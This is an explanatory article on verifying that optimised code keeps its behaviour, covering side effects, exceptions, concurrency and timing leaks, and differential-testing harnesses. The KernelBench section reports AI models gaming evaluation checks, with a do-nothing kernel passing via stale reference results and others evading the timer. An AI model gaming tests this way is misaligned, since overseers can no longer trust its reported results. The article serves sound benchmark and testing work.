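# Checking that optimised code still behaves the same: side effects, errors, concurrency and timing

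## What an output check compares and what it leaves out

Code optimisation means changing a program so that it runs faster or uses less memory but still does the same job. Programmers do it by hand, compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) do it on nearly every build, and AI models now do it on request. Each time, somebody has to decide whether the optimised version still does the same job as the original. They usually run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, which software engineers call differential testing. If the two versions return the same values on the inputs tried, they have output equivalence.

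Comparing return values does not check what else a function does or how long it takes. A function can return the right number and also write a file, change an object the caller passed to it, leave a connection open, or take longer for some passwords than for others.

### How projects accept a speed-up

In a typical software project, a developer proposes a change, the test suite runs automatically, and if every test passes, someone looks at the timings. Most of the tests assert that a function returns an expected value when called with given arguments. Benchmarks for AI systems follow the same routine, and their designers write down each part of it because they have to turn it into a score.

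*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks drawn from the histories of 10 codebases. Each task is based on a change in which an expert made the code faster. An AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) receives the codebase, a build script and a performance test. Its patch succeeds if it applies cleanly, passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the speed of the expert's version. The correctness checks are assertions on outputs, written by a language model that was given the expert's change.

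That score measures speed in more detail than correctness. Shetty and colleagues average the speed-ups with a harmonic mean, because under the more common geometric mean a patch that made one test 1,000 times faster and another 10 times slower would count as a tenfold gain. The harmonic mean of the same two results is about 0.2, a slowdown. Correctness is recorded only as whether the assertions pass or fail.

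*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tests correctness and speed separately. Its 498 tasks come from nine Python repositories, including numpy and pandas. Ma and colleagues check correctness with the repository's own unit tests and measure speed by timing a separate workload that they wrote for each task. The score is the model's speed-up divided by the expert's, so a model that reaches 1.2× where the expert reached 5× gets 0.24. A patch that breaks a test is scored as if it gave no speed-up. In their runs of eleven models from 2025, between 15% and 45% of the patches failed the unit tests, so checking outputs does reject many bad patches. They also used line coverage to confirm that at least one existing test runs the code that the expert edited. However, a test can execute a line without any assertion that depends on what the line does, so coverage is weak evidence that the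 tests check the edited code's behaviour.

KernelBench tests model-written kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Its evaluation code compares each kernel's output with a reference implementation's on random inputs, then times the kernel. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post about the revised benchmark, lists ways models defeated these checks. One kernel did nothing and passed because the evaluation code read the result from memory that still held the reference's answer. Other kernels computed on one of the processor's work queues while the timer covered a different one. The lab now recommends comparing measured times with the hardware's physical limits. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100 takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, so a faster result means something is wrong.

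Some KernelBench tasks had a different weakness, which was that the right answer hardly depended on the input. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks when it re-ran the benchmark, some of them for this reason. The average of a softmax, for example, is constant for a given input size because the softmax values always add up to one. A kernel that returned that constant would match the reference on any number of random inputs.

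### One function, six faulty rewrites

The Python function below reads a file of payments with one amount per line, writes a line to a log and returns the total. It is small enough to follow through every kind of check.

```python
def total_payments(path, token, log):
    if not hmac.compare_digest(token, TOKEN):
        raise PermissionError("wrong token")
    total = Decimal("0")
    with open(path) as f:
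        for line in f:
            total += Decimal(line)
    log.write(f"{path}: {total}\n")
    return total
```

The caller supplies a secret access token, and the library routine `hmac.compare_digest` compares it with the stored one. The routine is designed so that its running time does not reveal where the two differ. `Decimal` does exact decimal arithmetic at this scale. The `with` statement closes the payments file even if an error interrupts the loop. For a file that holds 12.50 and 7.25, the function returns 19.75.

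Each of the following versions also returns 19.75, and each saves some work.

| What differs | What the altered version does | Where the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Leaves out the log line | In the log, after any call |
| Error | Uses a quicker parser that counts an unreadable line as zero | On a damaged file: the original raises an error, the new version returns a total that is too low |
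| Leaked file handle | Keeps every payments file open and rewinds it on the next call | After calls on many different files, when the process reaches its limit on open files |
| Rounding | Adds binary floating-point numbers and formats the sum to two decimals | On a single payment of 1.005: the original returns 1.005, the new version 1.00 |
| Safety under threads | Collects the amounts in one shared list, which it empties at the start of each call | When two threads call the function at once and their payments mix |
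| Timing | Compares the tokens with `==` | Over many timed calls: the running time can reveal how many leading characters of a guess are right |

A test that supplies a tidy file and the right token and compares totals accepts all six. Even a careful author could write such a test, because amounts with three decimals are easy to forget when every currency in the test data has two.

### What counts as observable

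Observable behaviour is everything about a run that a stated observer can see. The definition includes the observer because different observers see different things. The code that calls `total_payments` gets a total or an exception. An auditor reads the log, the operating system tracks the number of open files, and an attacker on the network may be able to measure only how long the run takes. Dropping the log line is harmless if nobody reads the log, but it is a serious fault if the program has to account for its payments.

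The C language has long defined what a compiler must preserve, because compiler writers need to know this before they can rearrange a program. The standard describes how a program runs on an "abstract machine" and requires the real program to match it only in certain respects. In the 1999 version, the *Program execution* section requires them to match at least in accesses to volatile objects, the contents of files when the program ends, and the input and output of interactive devices, so that a prompt appears before the program waits for the answer.

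Marking data as volatile forces the compiler to carry out every read and write of it. Sebor (2015), in *volatile semantics for lvalues*, traces the keyword to code like an early UNIX routine that waited for a key press by repeatedly reading the keyboard's status register. Nothing in the program changes that register, so a compiler could treat the repeated reads as redundant. If it reused the first value, the program would never detect the key press.

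Programmers use the name "as-if rule" for the principle that a compiler may make any change to the program that leaves the listed effects as they were, as cppreference's *As-if rule* page explains. The C standard gives the example of the sum `a + 32760 + b + 5` on a machine whose integers run from −32,768 to 32,767, with a = −32,754 and b = −15. Worked from left to right, the partial sums are 6, −9 and −4. A compiler might instead add a and b first and then a single constant, 32,765, but a + b is −32,769, which is out of range. If the machine stops with an error on overflow, the rewrite makes a working program crash, so the rule doesn't allow it. If the machine silently wraps around, the result is still −4 and the rewrite is legal.

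This list hardly overlaps with what an ordinary output check compares. In C, the total that `total_payments` returns would be observable behaviour only if it later reached a file, a screen or a volatile object. A compiler may merge the function into its caller so that no return takes place. The log line is on the list, but the test ignores it. The C list describes a whole program from outside, whereas a test of one function checks it from the caller's side, so anyone judging a rewritten function needs both views.

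The list leaves out whether a program ends. Bogdan Barbu filed an issue about this on 6 November 2026 with WG14, the committee that maintains the C standard. A program consisting of one endless loop touches no file, device or volatile object, so on a literal reading a compiler could replace it with a program that exits at once. Barbu proposes adding termination to the list, and the issue is open.

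CompCert, a C compiler for safety-critical software, counts termination as part of a program's observable behaviour. Its developers had to define that term exactly because they proved that compilation preserves observable behaviour, using a proof assistant that checks each step by machine. CompCert's *Context and motivations* page defines a program's behaviour as the sequence of all its input and output calls and all its volatile reads and writes, together with whether it ends and whether it ends normally or on an error. In the CompCert source code, the trace entry for a system call contains the call's name, parameters and result. Under the theorem in the current CompCert manual, if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors" of the source. "Improves" allows for an optimisation that removes a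 run-time error, such as a division by zero whose result nothing uses. The proof covers the parser and the 15 compilation passes, but not preprocessing, assembling or linking.

Comparing traces is stricter than comparing final effects. Suppose a compiler replaces a call to `printf` with a different output function that writes the same text. The C rule permits the change because the resulting file is identical, but the trace differs because it records a different call. In *Requirements on a conforming implementation*, Nelson (2007) found that one passage of the C++ standard referred to the data in files at the end and another to calls to output functions. He also noted that some compilers already transformed some `printf` calls. The later wording, in the C++ standard's *General principles*, refers to the data in files.

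Execution time and memory use appear on neither list, and CompCert's developers explicitly exclude them. That is reasonable for a compiler, whose purpose is to change the running time, but it means that even a machine-checked proof that behaviour is preserved in this sense does not rule out the token leak in the last row of the table.

### How many runs it takes to judge a property

The six faults differ in how much the code must be run to expose them, and this determines which ones a better ordinary test can catch.

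One run is enough to reveal the missing log line, the swallowed error and the rounding fault, provided the test uses the right input (a damaged line, an amount of 1.005) and records the log and any exception along with the total. An output check misses these faults because its inputs don't trigger them or because it records too little, and extending the same check fixes both problems.

The leaked file handle causes a failure only after many calls. One file left open after the first call does no harm, but on a system that allows 1,024 open files per process, a common default on Linux, the failure comes after about a thousand different files. It may occur in another part of the program that tries to open a file. Tests that start each case in a fresh process never accumulate enough open files to trigger it. KernelBench had a similar problem in its own tasks. Its recurrent neural networks kept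 hidden state in internal buffers between calls, so a result could depend on what had run before. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab rewrote them to take the state as an input and return it as an output, so that a comparison can check it.

With the shared list, the outcome depends on how the operating system interleaves the threads. Two threads of n steps each can interleave in (2n)! / (n!)² ways, which is already 184,756 for ten steps each. A single call in a single thread runs the steps in only one order, and the fault cannot occur in that order. Requiring equal output is also the wrong test, because two correct runs of a threaded program may well write their log lines in different orders. The C++ standard requires only that a compiled program match one of the possible executions of its source. Outputs can therefore differ when the code is correct, and a match on one schedule is very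 little evidence of how the code behaves on others.

A single execution can still reveal the leak if it runs long enough, or the thread fault if it hits an unlucky schedule. Detecting timing that depends on a secret requires comparing runs. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, separates properties of individual traces from hyperproperties, which are properties of whole sets of traces. The standard example of a hyperproperty is noninterference, the requirement that secrets make no difference to what an outsider can see. No single run can violate it, because one measurement, such as a call taking 40 microseconds, doesn't show whether the time depends on the secret.

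Differential testing does make two runs, which invites the thought that it already covers this case. But it pairs the wrong ones. Output equivalence on a set of test inputs T means:

for every x in T: old(x) = new(x)

Timing that keeps a secret k safe requires something else:

for every public input x and all secrets k and k′: time(new, x, k) = time(new, x, k′)

The first line compares the old and new versions on the same input, while the second compares two runs of the new version alone, each with a different secret. A new version can satisfy the first line on every possible input and still fail the second.

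Proofs of compiler correctness have the same problem. Barthe notes that refinement, the relation behind such proofs, does not preserve security properties, and mainstream compilers do break constant-time code, whose branches and memory addresses are independent of secrets. Simon, Chisnall and Anderson point out in *What you get is what you C* that standard C gives programmers no way to specify that a piece of code must run in constant time, because the standard deals only with effects inside its abstract machine. For `total_payments`, a useful pair of runs would keep the caller's guess fixed and vary the stored token, so that the first few characters match in one run but not in the other. Both calls end in the same `PermissionError`, so comparing their results shows no difference.

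## Deciding which behaviour a change must preserve

An optimised program always differs from the original in some way, if only in the instructions it executes. Before the first run, whoever compares the two needs a written list of what must stay the same. Someone who writes the list afterwards will be tempted to leave out whatever the new version got wrong.

### The four parts of an equivalence statement

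Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, give this list a fixed form with four parts: the allowed inputs, the behaviour to compare, the assumptions about outside systems and a policy on time-outs. The old and new versions are equivalent under such a statement if

for every allowed input x: observed(old, x) = observed(new, x)

Here "observed" covers only the listed behaviour, and both versions run under the stated assumptions and time limits.

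The allowed inputs include the arguments and any state the program starts from, such as the contents of a file. Kachroo and colleagues found two programs that a benchmark had wrongly labelled equivalent. Both add up the first n digits after the decimal point of a/b. One does long division, while the other converts the quotient to text and reads off the digits. For 10/3 and n = 16, the first returns 48 and the second returns 50, because the computer rounds the quotient and prints it as 3.3333333333333335. They agree on 10/3 up to n = 15, so for that fraction they are equivalent only if the allowed inputs exclude larger values of n.

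The behaviour to compare can include return values, exceptions, effects on files or databases, changes to objects the caller can reach, and whether the run ends. Each item needs its own comparison rule. By default, Kachroo and colleagues require the same type of exception but let the user decide whether the message has to match. They also require outside effects to occur in the same order unless the statement declares that order doesn't matter.

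Researchers used an AI agent to compare 331 model-written bug fixes, all of which had passed their tests, with the projects' own fixes. By running the code, they confirmed that 94 (28.4%) behaved differently from the project's fix on at least one input. In one case from Django, a Python framework for websites, both fixes returned `None`, but the model's fix cleared cached data only for the default database. The true share may be higher, because the researchers ran only the fixes the agent had flagged. But a bug can have more than one acceptable fix, so some of the 94 may be good.

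Assumptions about outside systems matter when a rewrite changes when or how often a program accesses those systems. Reading a file once instead of twice preserves behaviour only if no other program changes the file between the two reads.

An optimised version may well finish a large input on which the old version times out. By default, Kachroo and colleagues count it as a mismatch when one version times out and the other finishes normally, but it makes more sense to rerun the old version with a longer limit or record the input as undecided. Two time-outs don't show that the versions agree. Kachroo and colleagues allow a third verdict, "unclear", for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

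### Documentation, standards and what callers rely on

The list naturally starts with the documentation. Python's backwards compatibility policy covers a public function's return value, side effects and raised exceptions for a given set of arguments. In Python-Dev's *draft pep*, an early mailing-list discussion of that policy, one participant proposed that the same arguments should give the same result in the next release. Another objected that this ignored side effects and exceptional conditions. Few internal functions have documentation that thorough, and `total_payments` has none.

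A language or interface standard is more precise, but it leaves a lot open so that it can fit many implementations. It also sets duties for the caller. If a program breaks certain rules, its behaviour is undefined, meaning that the standard sets no requirements for what happens and a compiler may assume that those rules are never broken.

Callers also rely on behaviour that nobody promised them. Google's engineers call this Hyrum's law, after their colleague Hyrum Wright: with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". *Software Engineering at Google* gives the example of the order in which a hash table returns its items. Most programmers know that they shouldn't rely on this order, but some do anyway. Some languages now randomise it to discourage them, but some code uses the random order as a crude source of random numbers and would break if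 the randomness were removed.

A developer can read the documentation and the standard in advance, but has to discover what callers rely on by searching their code, running their tests or waiting for complaints. Searching and testing callers' code may be feasible inside one company, but the maintainers of a public library can't see most of the programs that use it.

### The faster `memcpy` that broke Flash

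The C function `memcpy` copies a block of memory. The C and POSIX standards leave its behaviour undefined when the source and destination overlap, and programmers are supposed to use `memmove` in that case. In 2010 the developers of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, added a faster `memcpy` that copied backwards from the end of the block on some processors.

The direction of a memory copy matters only when the source and destination overlap. Suppose memory holds ABCDEF and a program copies the last four letters to the start, one at a time. Copying forwards puts CDEF there, as intended. Copying backwards overwrites C and D before they are copied, so the first four letters become EFEF.

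On 29 September 2010, a Fedora Linux user reported distorted sound from Adobe's Flash player after moving to Fedora 14 (JCHuynh, 2010, *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*). Other users swapped glibc versions until they found the one where the distortion began. One of them then ran Flash under Valgrind, a tool that checks memory use, and found that it was copying 1,280 bytes to an address 1,024 bytes lower, so the source and destination overlapped by 256 bytes. The distortion disappeared under Valgrind because Valgrind substitutes its own `memcpy`, which handles overlap safely.

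Andreas Schwab, who handled the bug report at Fedora, replied "Tell adobe." He argued that Flash had broken a rule that every C programmer knows. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, did not dispute the rule, but he argued that bugs happen, that users don't care whose fault they are, and that nobody had shown a benefit to weigh against the damage. He said the Linux kernel's developers try to keep even unintended behaviour working if people depend on it.

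The two sides also disagreed about the speed-up. Ma Ling explained in the thread that some processors compare only part of each memory address, so they can make a read wait for an earlier write to a different place. Copying backwards can avoid the wait. Ling reported gains of up to 1.5 times for 1,024-byte copies on a Core i7. In Torvalds's tests of 1,280-byte copies, his own simple forward routine was slightly faster when the data was already in the processor's cache. On uncached data, it was faster in six of ten noisy runs. Both sets of figures come from small copying tests, so they do not measure how much time an ordinary program would save.

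Fedora's steering committee took up the glibc incompatibility with Adobe Flash after jwrdegoede, in *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, conceded that the glibc developers were technically right but asked for a remedy for users. Opponents replied that a workaround could slow down correct programs and would remove the pressure on Adobe to fix Flash. The committee asked the maintainers to reconsider but declined to force them.

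Torvalds then asked on glibc's Sourceware bug tracker for `memcpy` to behave like `memmove` permanently and for everyone. He argued that for copies of 80 bytes or more, the extra check would add a couple of cycles that nobody would notice. Ulrich Drepper, a glibc maintainer, refused to let faulty programs limit future versions of the function, but he offered a compromise. According to the Linux man-pages' *memcpy(3)*, since glibc 2.14 programs linked against an older version get a `memcpy` that handles overlap safely, while newly linked programs get the fast one.

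This protects programs that nobody will test again, and it relies on developers to test the ones they rebuild. Torvalds objected that glibc chooses a copying routine to suit the processor, so a developer may test one routine while users run another. A participant on the other side pointed out that an overlap can result from a wrong length, in which case a tolerant `memcpy` would hide a worse bug. Both are good arguments, and neither depends on what the standard permits, which everyone in the dispute agreed on.

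In 2013 a developer reported on the same tracker that the backward copy also made copying memory-mapped files much slower, because it defeated a hint to the operating system to expect sequential reads. No test of the copied bytes would catch this slowdown.

Glibc's developers later made the opposite choice with the sorting function `qsort`. Zanella removed its merge sort in a code change titled *stdlib* (2023). Merge sort is stable, so it keeps items that compare as equal in their original order. Neither C nor POSIX requires that, but several programs relied on it. Eleven weeks later Zanella restored merge sort in another change titled *stdlib* (2024), citing Hyrum's law. The replacement had turned out to be no faster, so reverting did not slow `qsort` down. Programs that need a stable sort can still fail when memory runs out, because `qsort` then switches to a method that isn't stable.

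### How refactoring researchers define preservation

Refactoring restructures code to make it easier to work with while keeping its behaviour, so researchers who test refactoring tools have had to define what counts as the same behaviour. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) follows the definition behind SafeRefactor, a tool that generates tests and runs them on the code before and after the change. Under this definition, the new version must compile, and the same calling code, run unchanged against both versions, must get the same return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible state.

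In one of their examples, a Java program printed the first element of an array only if a condition held. The refactoring tool in IntelliJ IDEA, a Java editor, moved the test into a new method and passed the element as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it makes the call, so with an empty array the new program stops with an error even when the condition is false. People make the same mistake when they optimise by hand, for example when they move a calculation that can fail out of a branch to avoid repeating it.

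Gheyi and colleagues collected 41 reported refactoring bugs that changed behaviour and could expose each one with a single test, averaging 15 lines. People had already noticed these bugs, so subtler ones may need more testing. When the researchers asked AI models to write such tests, they ruled out any that relied on time, concurrency, the network or the file system.

Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) use a wider definition of behaviour in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, adding timing and synchronisation to outputs, exceptions and visible state. They instruct an AI model to treat added logging, a different type of exception or a different order of evaluation as a possible change in behaviour. The model catches most changes but also raises false alarms. It sees only the edited lines and doesn't run the program, so it can notice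 that someone has removed a lock but can't measure a delay.

An optimisation changes how long a call takes, so the list of behaviour to preserve must treat that time separately from what an observer can learn from it. The list must also mark any behaviour that may change in only one direction.

### The list for `total_payments`

Suppose the payments function's allowed inputs are any path, any ASCII token and an open log. The file may be missing, empty or damaged, and amounts may have any number of decimal places. No other program changes the file during a call, and every write to the log succeeds. Each call has a 60-second limit, and if the old version needs longer, the tester reruns it with a higher limit.

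| Behaviour | Mark | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Returned total | Must match | The same `Decimal`, including trailing zeros: 3.00 and 3 are equal as numbers but look different in the log |
| Type of error | Must match | A wrong token raises `PermissionError` even if the file is missing |
| Wording of the error message | May differ | Only if no caller searches the text |
| Log | Must match | One line after a successful call, none after a failed one |
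| Order of log lines from simultaneous calls | May differ | It depends on how the threads happen to run |
| Files left open after a call | Must match | None, even after an error |
| Running time | May only improve | Median time on an agreed set of small and large files |
| Peak memory | May differ | Up to an agreed limit, since a faster version may read the whole file at once |
| Effect of the stored token on running time | Must match | The time must not reveal where a guess goes wrong |

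The rule about `PermissionError` prevents a caller without a valid token from finding out which files exist. A version that opened the file before checking the token would raise `FileNotFoundError` for a missing file, even if the caller's token was invalid.

Marking a behaviour "may only improve" means little without agreed inputs and an agreed measure. For example, a version that splits the work among several processes may be faster on a million payments but slower on two. "May differ" is the mark most likely to be wrong, because it assumes that no caller depends on the behaviour. Before anyone changes the words "wrong token", for instance, it is worth searching for scripts that look for them.

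### When a difference is wanted

Sometimes the old behaviour is a mistake. Python's `Decimal` accepts the text `NaN`, short for "not a number". If one line of the payments file reads `NaN`, the original function returns `NaN` as the total and logs it without raising an error. A rewrite with a stricter parser would raise an error, which is probably better, but the comparison would show a mismatch.

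Python's compatibility policy allows reasonable bug fixes. Kachroo and colleagues call a loss of required behaviour a possible regression and added behaviour a possible extension. They note that comparing two programs can't show whether an extension is welcome, because that depends on what the change was meant to do.

It is safest to fix the bug in the old version first, as a separate change, and then compare the optimised version with the repaired one. The comparison can then stay strict, and if a caller turns out to have relied on `NaN`, the developers know which change to undo. If both changes have to go in together, the list should give the exact input and the new result (a file with a `NaN` line raises an error). If the developer finds the difference only during testing, they have to amend the list and run the whole comparison again. A looser exemption, such as "results may differ on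 damaged files", would also allow the quick parser that counts an unreadable payment as zero.

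## Building a harness that compares more than return values

With a written list of behaviour to preserve, a developer can build a harness, a program that runs both versions on the same input, records what each one does and reports the differences. Tests normally need an oracle, a rule that decides whether a result is correct. Differential testing needs no separate oracle because it compares programs that should behave alike, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*. For optimised code, the old version serves as the oracle, so nobody has to work out the right total for every payments file. However, the harness also treats the old version's bugs as correct.

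This sketch runs one version of `total_payments` once and returns a record of what happened (imports omitted):

```python
def observe(function, payments, token):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as folder:
        path = os.path.join(folder, "payments.txt")
        Path(path).write_bytes(payments)
        log, out, err = io.StringIO(), io.StringIO(), io.StringIO()
        value = error = None
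        with redirect_stdout(out), redirect_stderr(err):
            try:
                value = function(path, token, log)
            except Exception as e:
                error = type(e).__name__
        files = {p.name: p.read_bytes() for p in Path(folder).iterdir()}
    return {"value": repr(value), "error": error,
            "log": log.getvalue().replace(folder, "FOLDER"),
            "stdout": out.getvalue(), "stderr": err.getvalue(),
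            "files": files}
```

The versions agree on an input if `observe(old, payments, token)` equals `observe(new, payments, token)`. Running this comparison on a tidy file, a file with a damaged line and a file with an amount of 1.005 exposes the missing log line, the swallowed error and the rounding fault. The other three faults don't show in single calls like these.

### Starting both versions from the same state

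The sketch creates a new folder, payments file and log for every run, so nothing the first version leaves behind can affect the second. If the two versions share state, the comparison can damage it. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a library that runs old and new code side by side inside a live application, returns the old code's result to the caller and records mismatches, exceptions and running times. In CIO's *GitHub's Scientist puts Ruby rewrites to the test*, GitHub's Toth warns against using it on code with side effects, because both versions would write to the same production database.

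A program with wider effects needs a fresh container or a restored database snapshot before each run. Starting a new process for each version also resets global variables and any caches that survive between calls.

Clocks and random numbers are inputs too, even though they aren't passed as arguments. The harness can replace the clock with a fixed time and give the random number generator the same seed in both runs. A shared seed works only if both versions draw random numbers in the same order. Suppose the old version draws one for every customer, and the new version skips customers with nothing to pay. After the first skipped customer, the two versions give the same customer different numbers, although both may be correct. It is safer to generate one number per customer in advance and pass the list to both versions.

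Code that waits for a deadline can loop forever if the clock is frozen. Moving the clock forward by a second at each reading avoids this, but then a version that reads the clock less often gets different times. The test should instead advance the clock explicitly.

### Recording each channel

Each kind of behaviour reaches the harness through its own channel, and each channel has its own typical false alarms.

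| Channel | How to capture it | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Return value | Convert it to text that includes its type | Memory addresses in an object's default text, the order of items in a set |
| Changed arguments | Give each version its own deep copy (a copy of the object and everything inside it) and compare the copies afterwards | Internal bookkeeping inside the object, such as a stored intermediate result |
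| Exception | Catch it and record the type, plus the message if the list requires it | File paths or line numbers in the message |
| Standard output and error | Redirect both streams, separately | Timestamps, process numbers, progress bars |
| Exit code | Read it from the operating system when the process ends | The harness kills a slow run, which also gives a failure code |
| Files | Compare contents before and after, or use a tool that watches for changes | Modification times, random names of temporary files |
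| System calls | Trace the program's requests to the operating system | Buffering, memory management, extra clock readings |
| Final state | Export the database and global variables after the run | Automatically assigned record numbers, rows in no fixed order |

The sketch compares the `repr` output of return values, which avoids two problems with `==`. An `==` comparison would miss changes to trailing zeros, which must be preserved according to the list for `total_payments`. It would also report a difference between two identical `NaN` totals, because Python treats `NaN` as unequal to itself.

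The sketch checks for files only in its own folder, so a version that left a temporary file elsewhere would pass. Running each version in a container and comparing the whole file system would catch that file.

### Normalising, comparing and shrinking

Before comparing two records, the harness normalises them to remove differences that don't matter. The log line in `total_payments` contains the file's path, which includes a temporary folder with a new random name each time. Without the `replace` in the sketch, every successful call would count as a mismatch.

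Each such rule can also hide a fault. A rule that blanks out all digits in the log to remove timestamps would also hide a wrong total. Removing the cause of an irrelevant difference is better where possible, for example by running both versions in folders with the same name.

Comparing the old version with itself shows how much the output varies when the code hasn't changed. X's *Diffy* (2015) presents a tool that sends each request to three copies of a web service, one running the new code and two running the old. If a reply contains a random true-or-false field, the two old copies agree half the time, and the new copy differs from the first old copy half the time. So on 25% of requests the old copies agree and the new one differs, which looks like a fault. Diffy therefore counts disagreements over all requests and ignores a field if the old copies disagree with each other about as often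 as old and new do. But it would also miss a fault that made the new version always return "true", because the new version would still disagree with the old one half the time.

A harness sometimes needs to check that behaviour has changed as intended. Trail of Bits' *Introducing DIFFER, a new tool for testing and validating transformed programs* (2024) describes a harness for testing programs after another tool has removed unneeded features. Users choose comparators for return codes, console text and output files, or write their own to allow for differences such as timestamps. They also mark which inputs should now give a different result, and DIFFER reports unexpected matches as well as unexpected mismatches. Of 90 cut-down programs, 25 crashed or gave wrong results in features that should have been kept, and another 39 still had features that should have been removed. A developer who fixes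 a bug and optimises in the same change can use the same method to check that the fix works and that nothing else changed.

A harness can report more differences than anyone has time to read. Adobe described this as one of the greatest challenges of differential testing at ICSE 2020, a software engineering conference.

Shrinking each difference to a small case makes the reports quicker to read. Suppose the old version raises an error on a file of 1,000 payments and the new version returns a total. The harness cuts the file in half, runs both versions on each half and keeps a half on which they still differ. After about ten rounds, only the line that triggers the error is left. If neither half shows the difference alone, the harness tries removing smaller pieces. At every step it should check for the same kind of difference (the old version raises an error and the new one doesn't), or it may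 end up isolating an unrelated rounding mismatch. Often many reports shrink to the same few lines, and the developer can then treat them as one.

### The TRACTOR harness

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called TRACTOR to translate C programs automatically into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators. Translation changes more than optimisation does, but the tester still has to check whether the new code behaves like the old. The laboratory has published its harness, which is described in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026).

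Each test is a "test vector", a file that holds one input and the expected results. For a complete program, the input consists of command-line arguments (`argv`), standard input (`stdin`) and environment variables (`env`). The expected results are standard output (`stdout`), standard error (`stderr`) and the return code (`rc`). The expected output and error text can each be a pattern instead of fixed text, which allows for small differences in printed decimals. Vectors for a library instead use `lib_state_in` and `lib_state_out` to hold inputs and outputs, such as arguments and return values. The last field, `has_ub`, describes any undefined behaviour that the input triggers.

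Tests that involve files use a larger format, which adds a setup script, a folder of resources and an archive of the files that the program should create, modify or delete. The setup script can create folders or configure a network interface, so every run starts from the same state.

Test Runner builds the C or Rust project, starts a container for each vector and runs the setup script. It then calls Cando, which runs the program or library function and compares the results with the vector. Meanwhile Falco, a security monitoring tool, tracks file changes, and Test Runner checks them against the archive. A translation counts as correct only if it matches on every vector. Test Runner also runs the vectors on the original C programs, which catches incorrect expected results.

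The boundary at which the harness compares the two versions determines how much the new version can change. A translator may reorganise a complete program's internal functions as long as the same input still gives the same output. A translated library must keep its function names and signatures, because other programs call those functions directly. Likewise, in optimisation, a harness that tests every internal function would reject a faster program that merges two of them.

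Undefined behaviour is a problem for any harness that uses old C code as the oracle, because the C standard doesn't define a right answer. Okhravi and colleagues use the compiled program as the reference. If the C code, compiled with Clang on their test machine, reliably gives a certain output, the Rust version should give it too. In their words, "C means what LLVM does" (LLVM is the set of compiler components behind Clang). Under this rule, the faster `memcpy` that distorted Flash's sound would have counted as wrong. But the harness skips every vector marked `has_ub` and leaves those cases to informal review, so the automatic score doesn't test the rule on known cases of undefined behaviour.

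The rule suits someone replacing a program that people already use, because those users depend on what the compiled program does. It suits compiler changes less well, because the old output may depend on one compiler's choices. Testers can guard against this by building the old version at two optimisation levels before testing. If the two builds give different results, the code may contain undefined behaviour, and somebody has to decide which result to keep.

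TRACTOR's harness covers most of the channels in the table. It doesn't compare system calls, and the first two sets of test programs leave out concurrency. Okhravi and colleagues expect to extend their definition of equivalence as they add features such as networking.

### CrossHair and ChangeGuard

Testing a whole program requires a way to run it, and the changed function is often hard to reach from outside. Two Python tools compare the old and new versions of the function directly.

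CrossHair's *The Details* documents a command called `diffbehavior`, which uses a constraint solver to look for arguments on which two functions differ. In one example, two functions remove item `i` from a list. The first runs `a[i:i+1] = []` and the second runs `a[:] = a[:i] + a[i+1:]`. Both return nothing, so comparing return values can't reveal a difference. For the list [9, 0] and i = −1, the first leaves the list unchanged and the second changes it to [9, 9, 0]. CrossHair finds the difference because it copies the arguments and compares them after the call.

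The user chooses how strictly CrossHair matches exceptions. `ALL` treats all exceptions as equivalent, `SAME_TYPE` compares their types, and `TYPE_AND_MESSAGE` compares their types and messages. The list for `total_payments` requires `SAME_TYPE`, because `ALL` would accept a `FileNotFoundError` in place of a `PermissionError`.

CrossHair runs the code with arguments it makes up, so it blocks side effects unless the user allows them. It would stop `total_payments` from opening its file. A developer could move the addition into a separate function, check that function with CrossHair and test the file handling with an ordinary harness. CrossHair's documentation recommends using the tool on small pieces of logic. It also warns that CrossHair handles only deterministic code and that finding no difference does not prove equivalence.

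*ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2025) handles hard-to-reach code by running the changed function outside its project. When the function needs a value that is missing, a small language model predicts what kind would fit (an integer, a list, an object), and the tool makes one up. The old and new versions get equal values, and the new version gets a deep copy so that the two can't interfere. ChangeGuard then compares arguments and return values, console output, calls to outside functions, and exceptions that the programmer raised on purpose. It ignores other exceptions because its made-up values may have caused them.

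One of the faults it found was in Scrapy, a library for collecting web pages. A developer had shortened the code that sets how many times to retry a request, using Python's `or` to fall back on a default. Python treats zero as false, so a request that asked for no retries now got the default number. The developers noticed and fixed the fault several days later.

Gröninger and colleagues labelled 224 code changes by hand and found that 131 of them changed behaviour. ChangeGuard caught 91 (69.5%), while the projects' own tests caught 10 (7.6%). The gap is partly due to 92 of the 131 changes for which the researchers got no test result, for instance because the project didn't build. The tests caught 10 of the other 39, or about a quarter.

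ChangeGuard also raised 27 false alarms among the 93 harmless changes. In 21 of those false alarms, the change moved, removed or altered a call to an outside function. ChangeGuard doesn't run those functions, so it can't check whether the difference matters. This is a serious limitation for optimised code, because removing repeated calls is one of the most common ways to save time.

### Why identical system calls are too strict a test

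A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. Programs affect the outside world almost entirely through these calls, so comparing them seems an obvious way to catch side effects. A trace lists the calls in order, with each one's name, arguments, return value and duration (*Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments*, 2026).

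Multi-variant execution, a technique from security research, runs two or more versions of a program at once on the same inputs. In the usual design, which *DMON* (2019) describes, a monitor suspends each version at every system call and lets it continue only after comparing the calls and their arguments.

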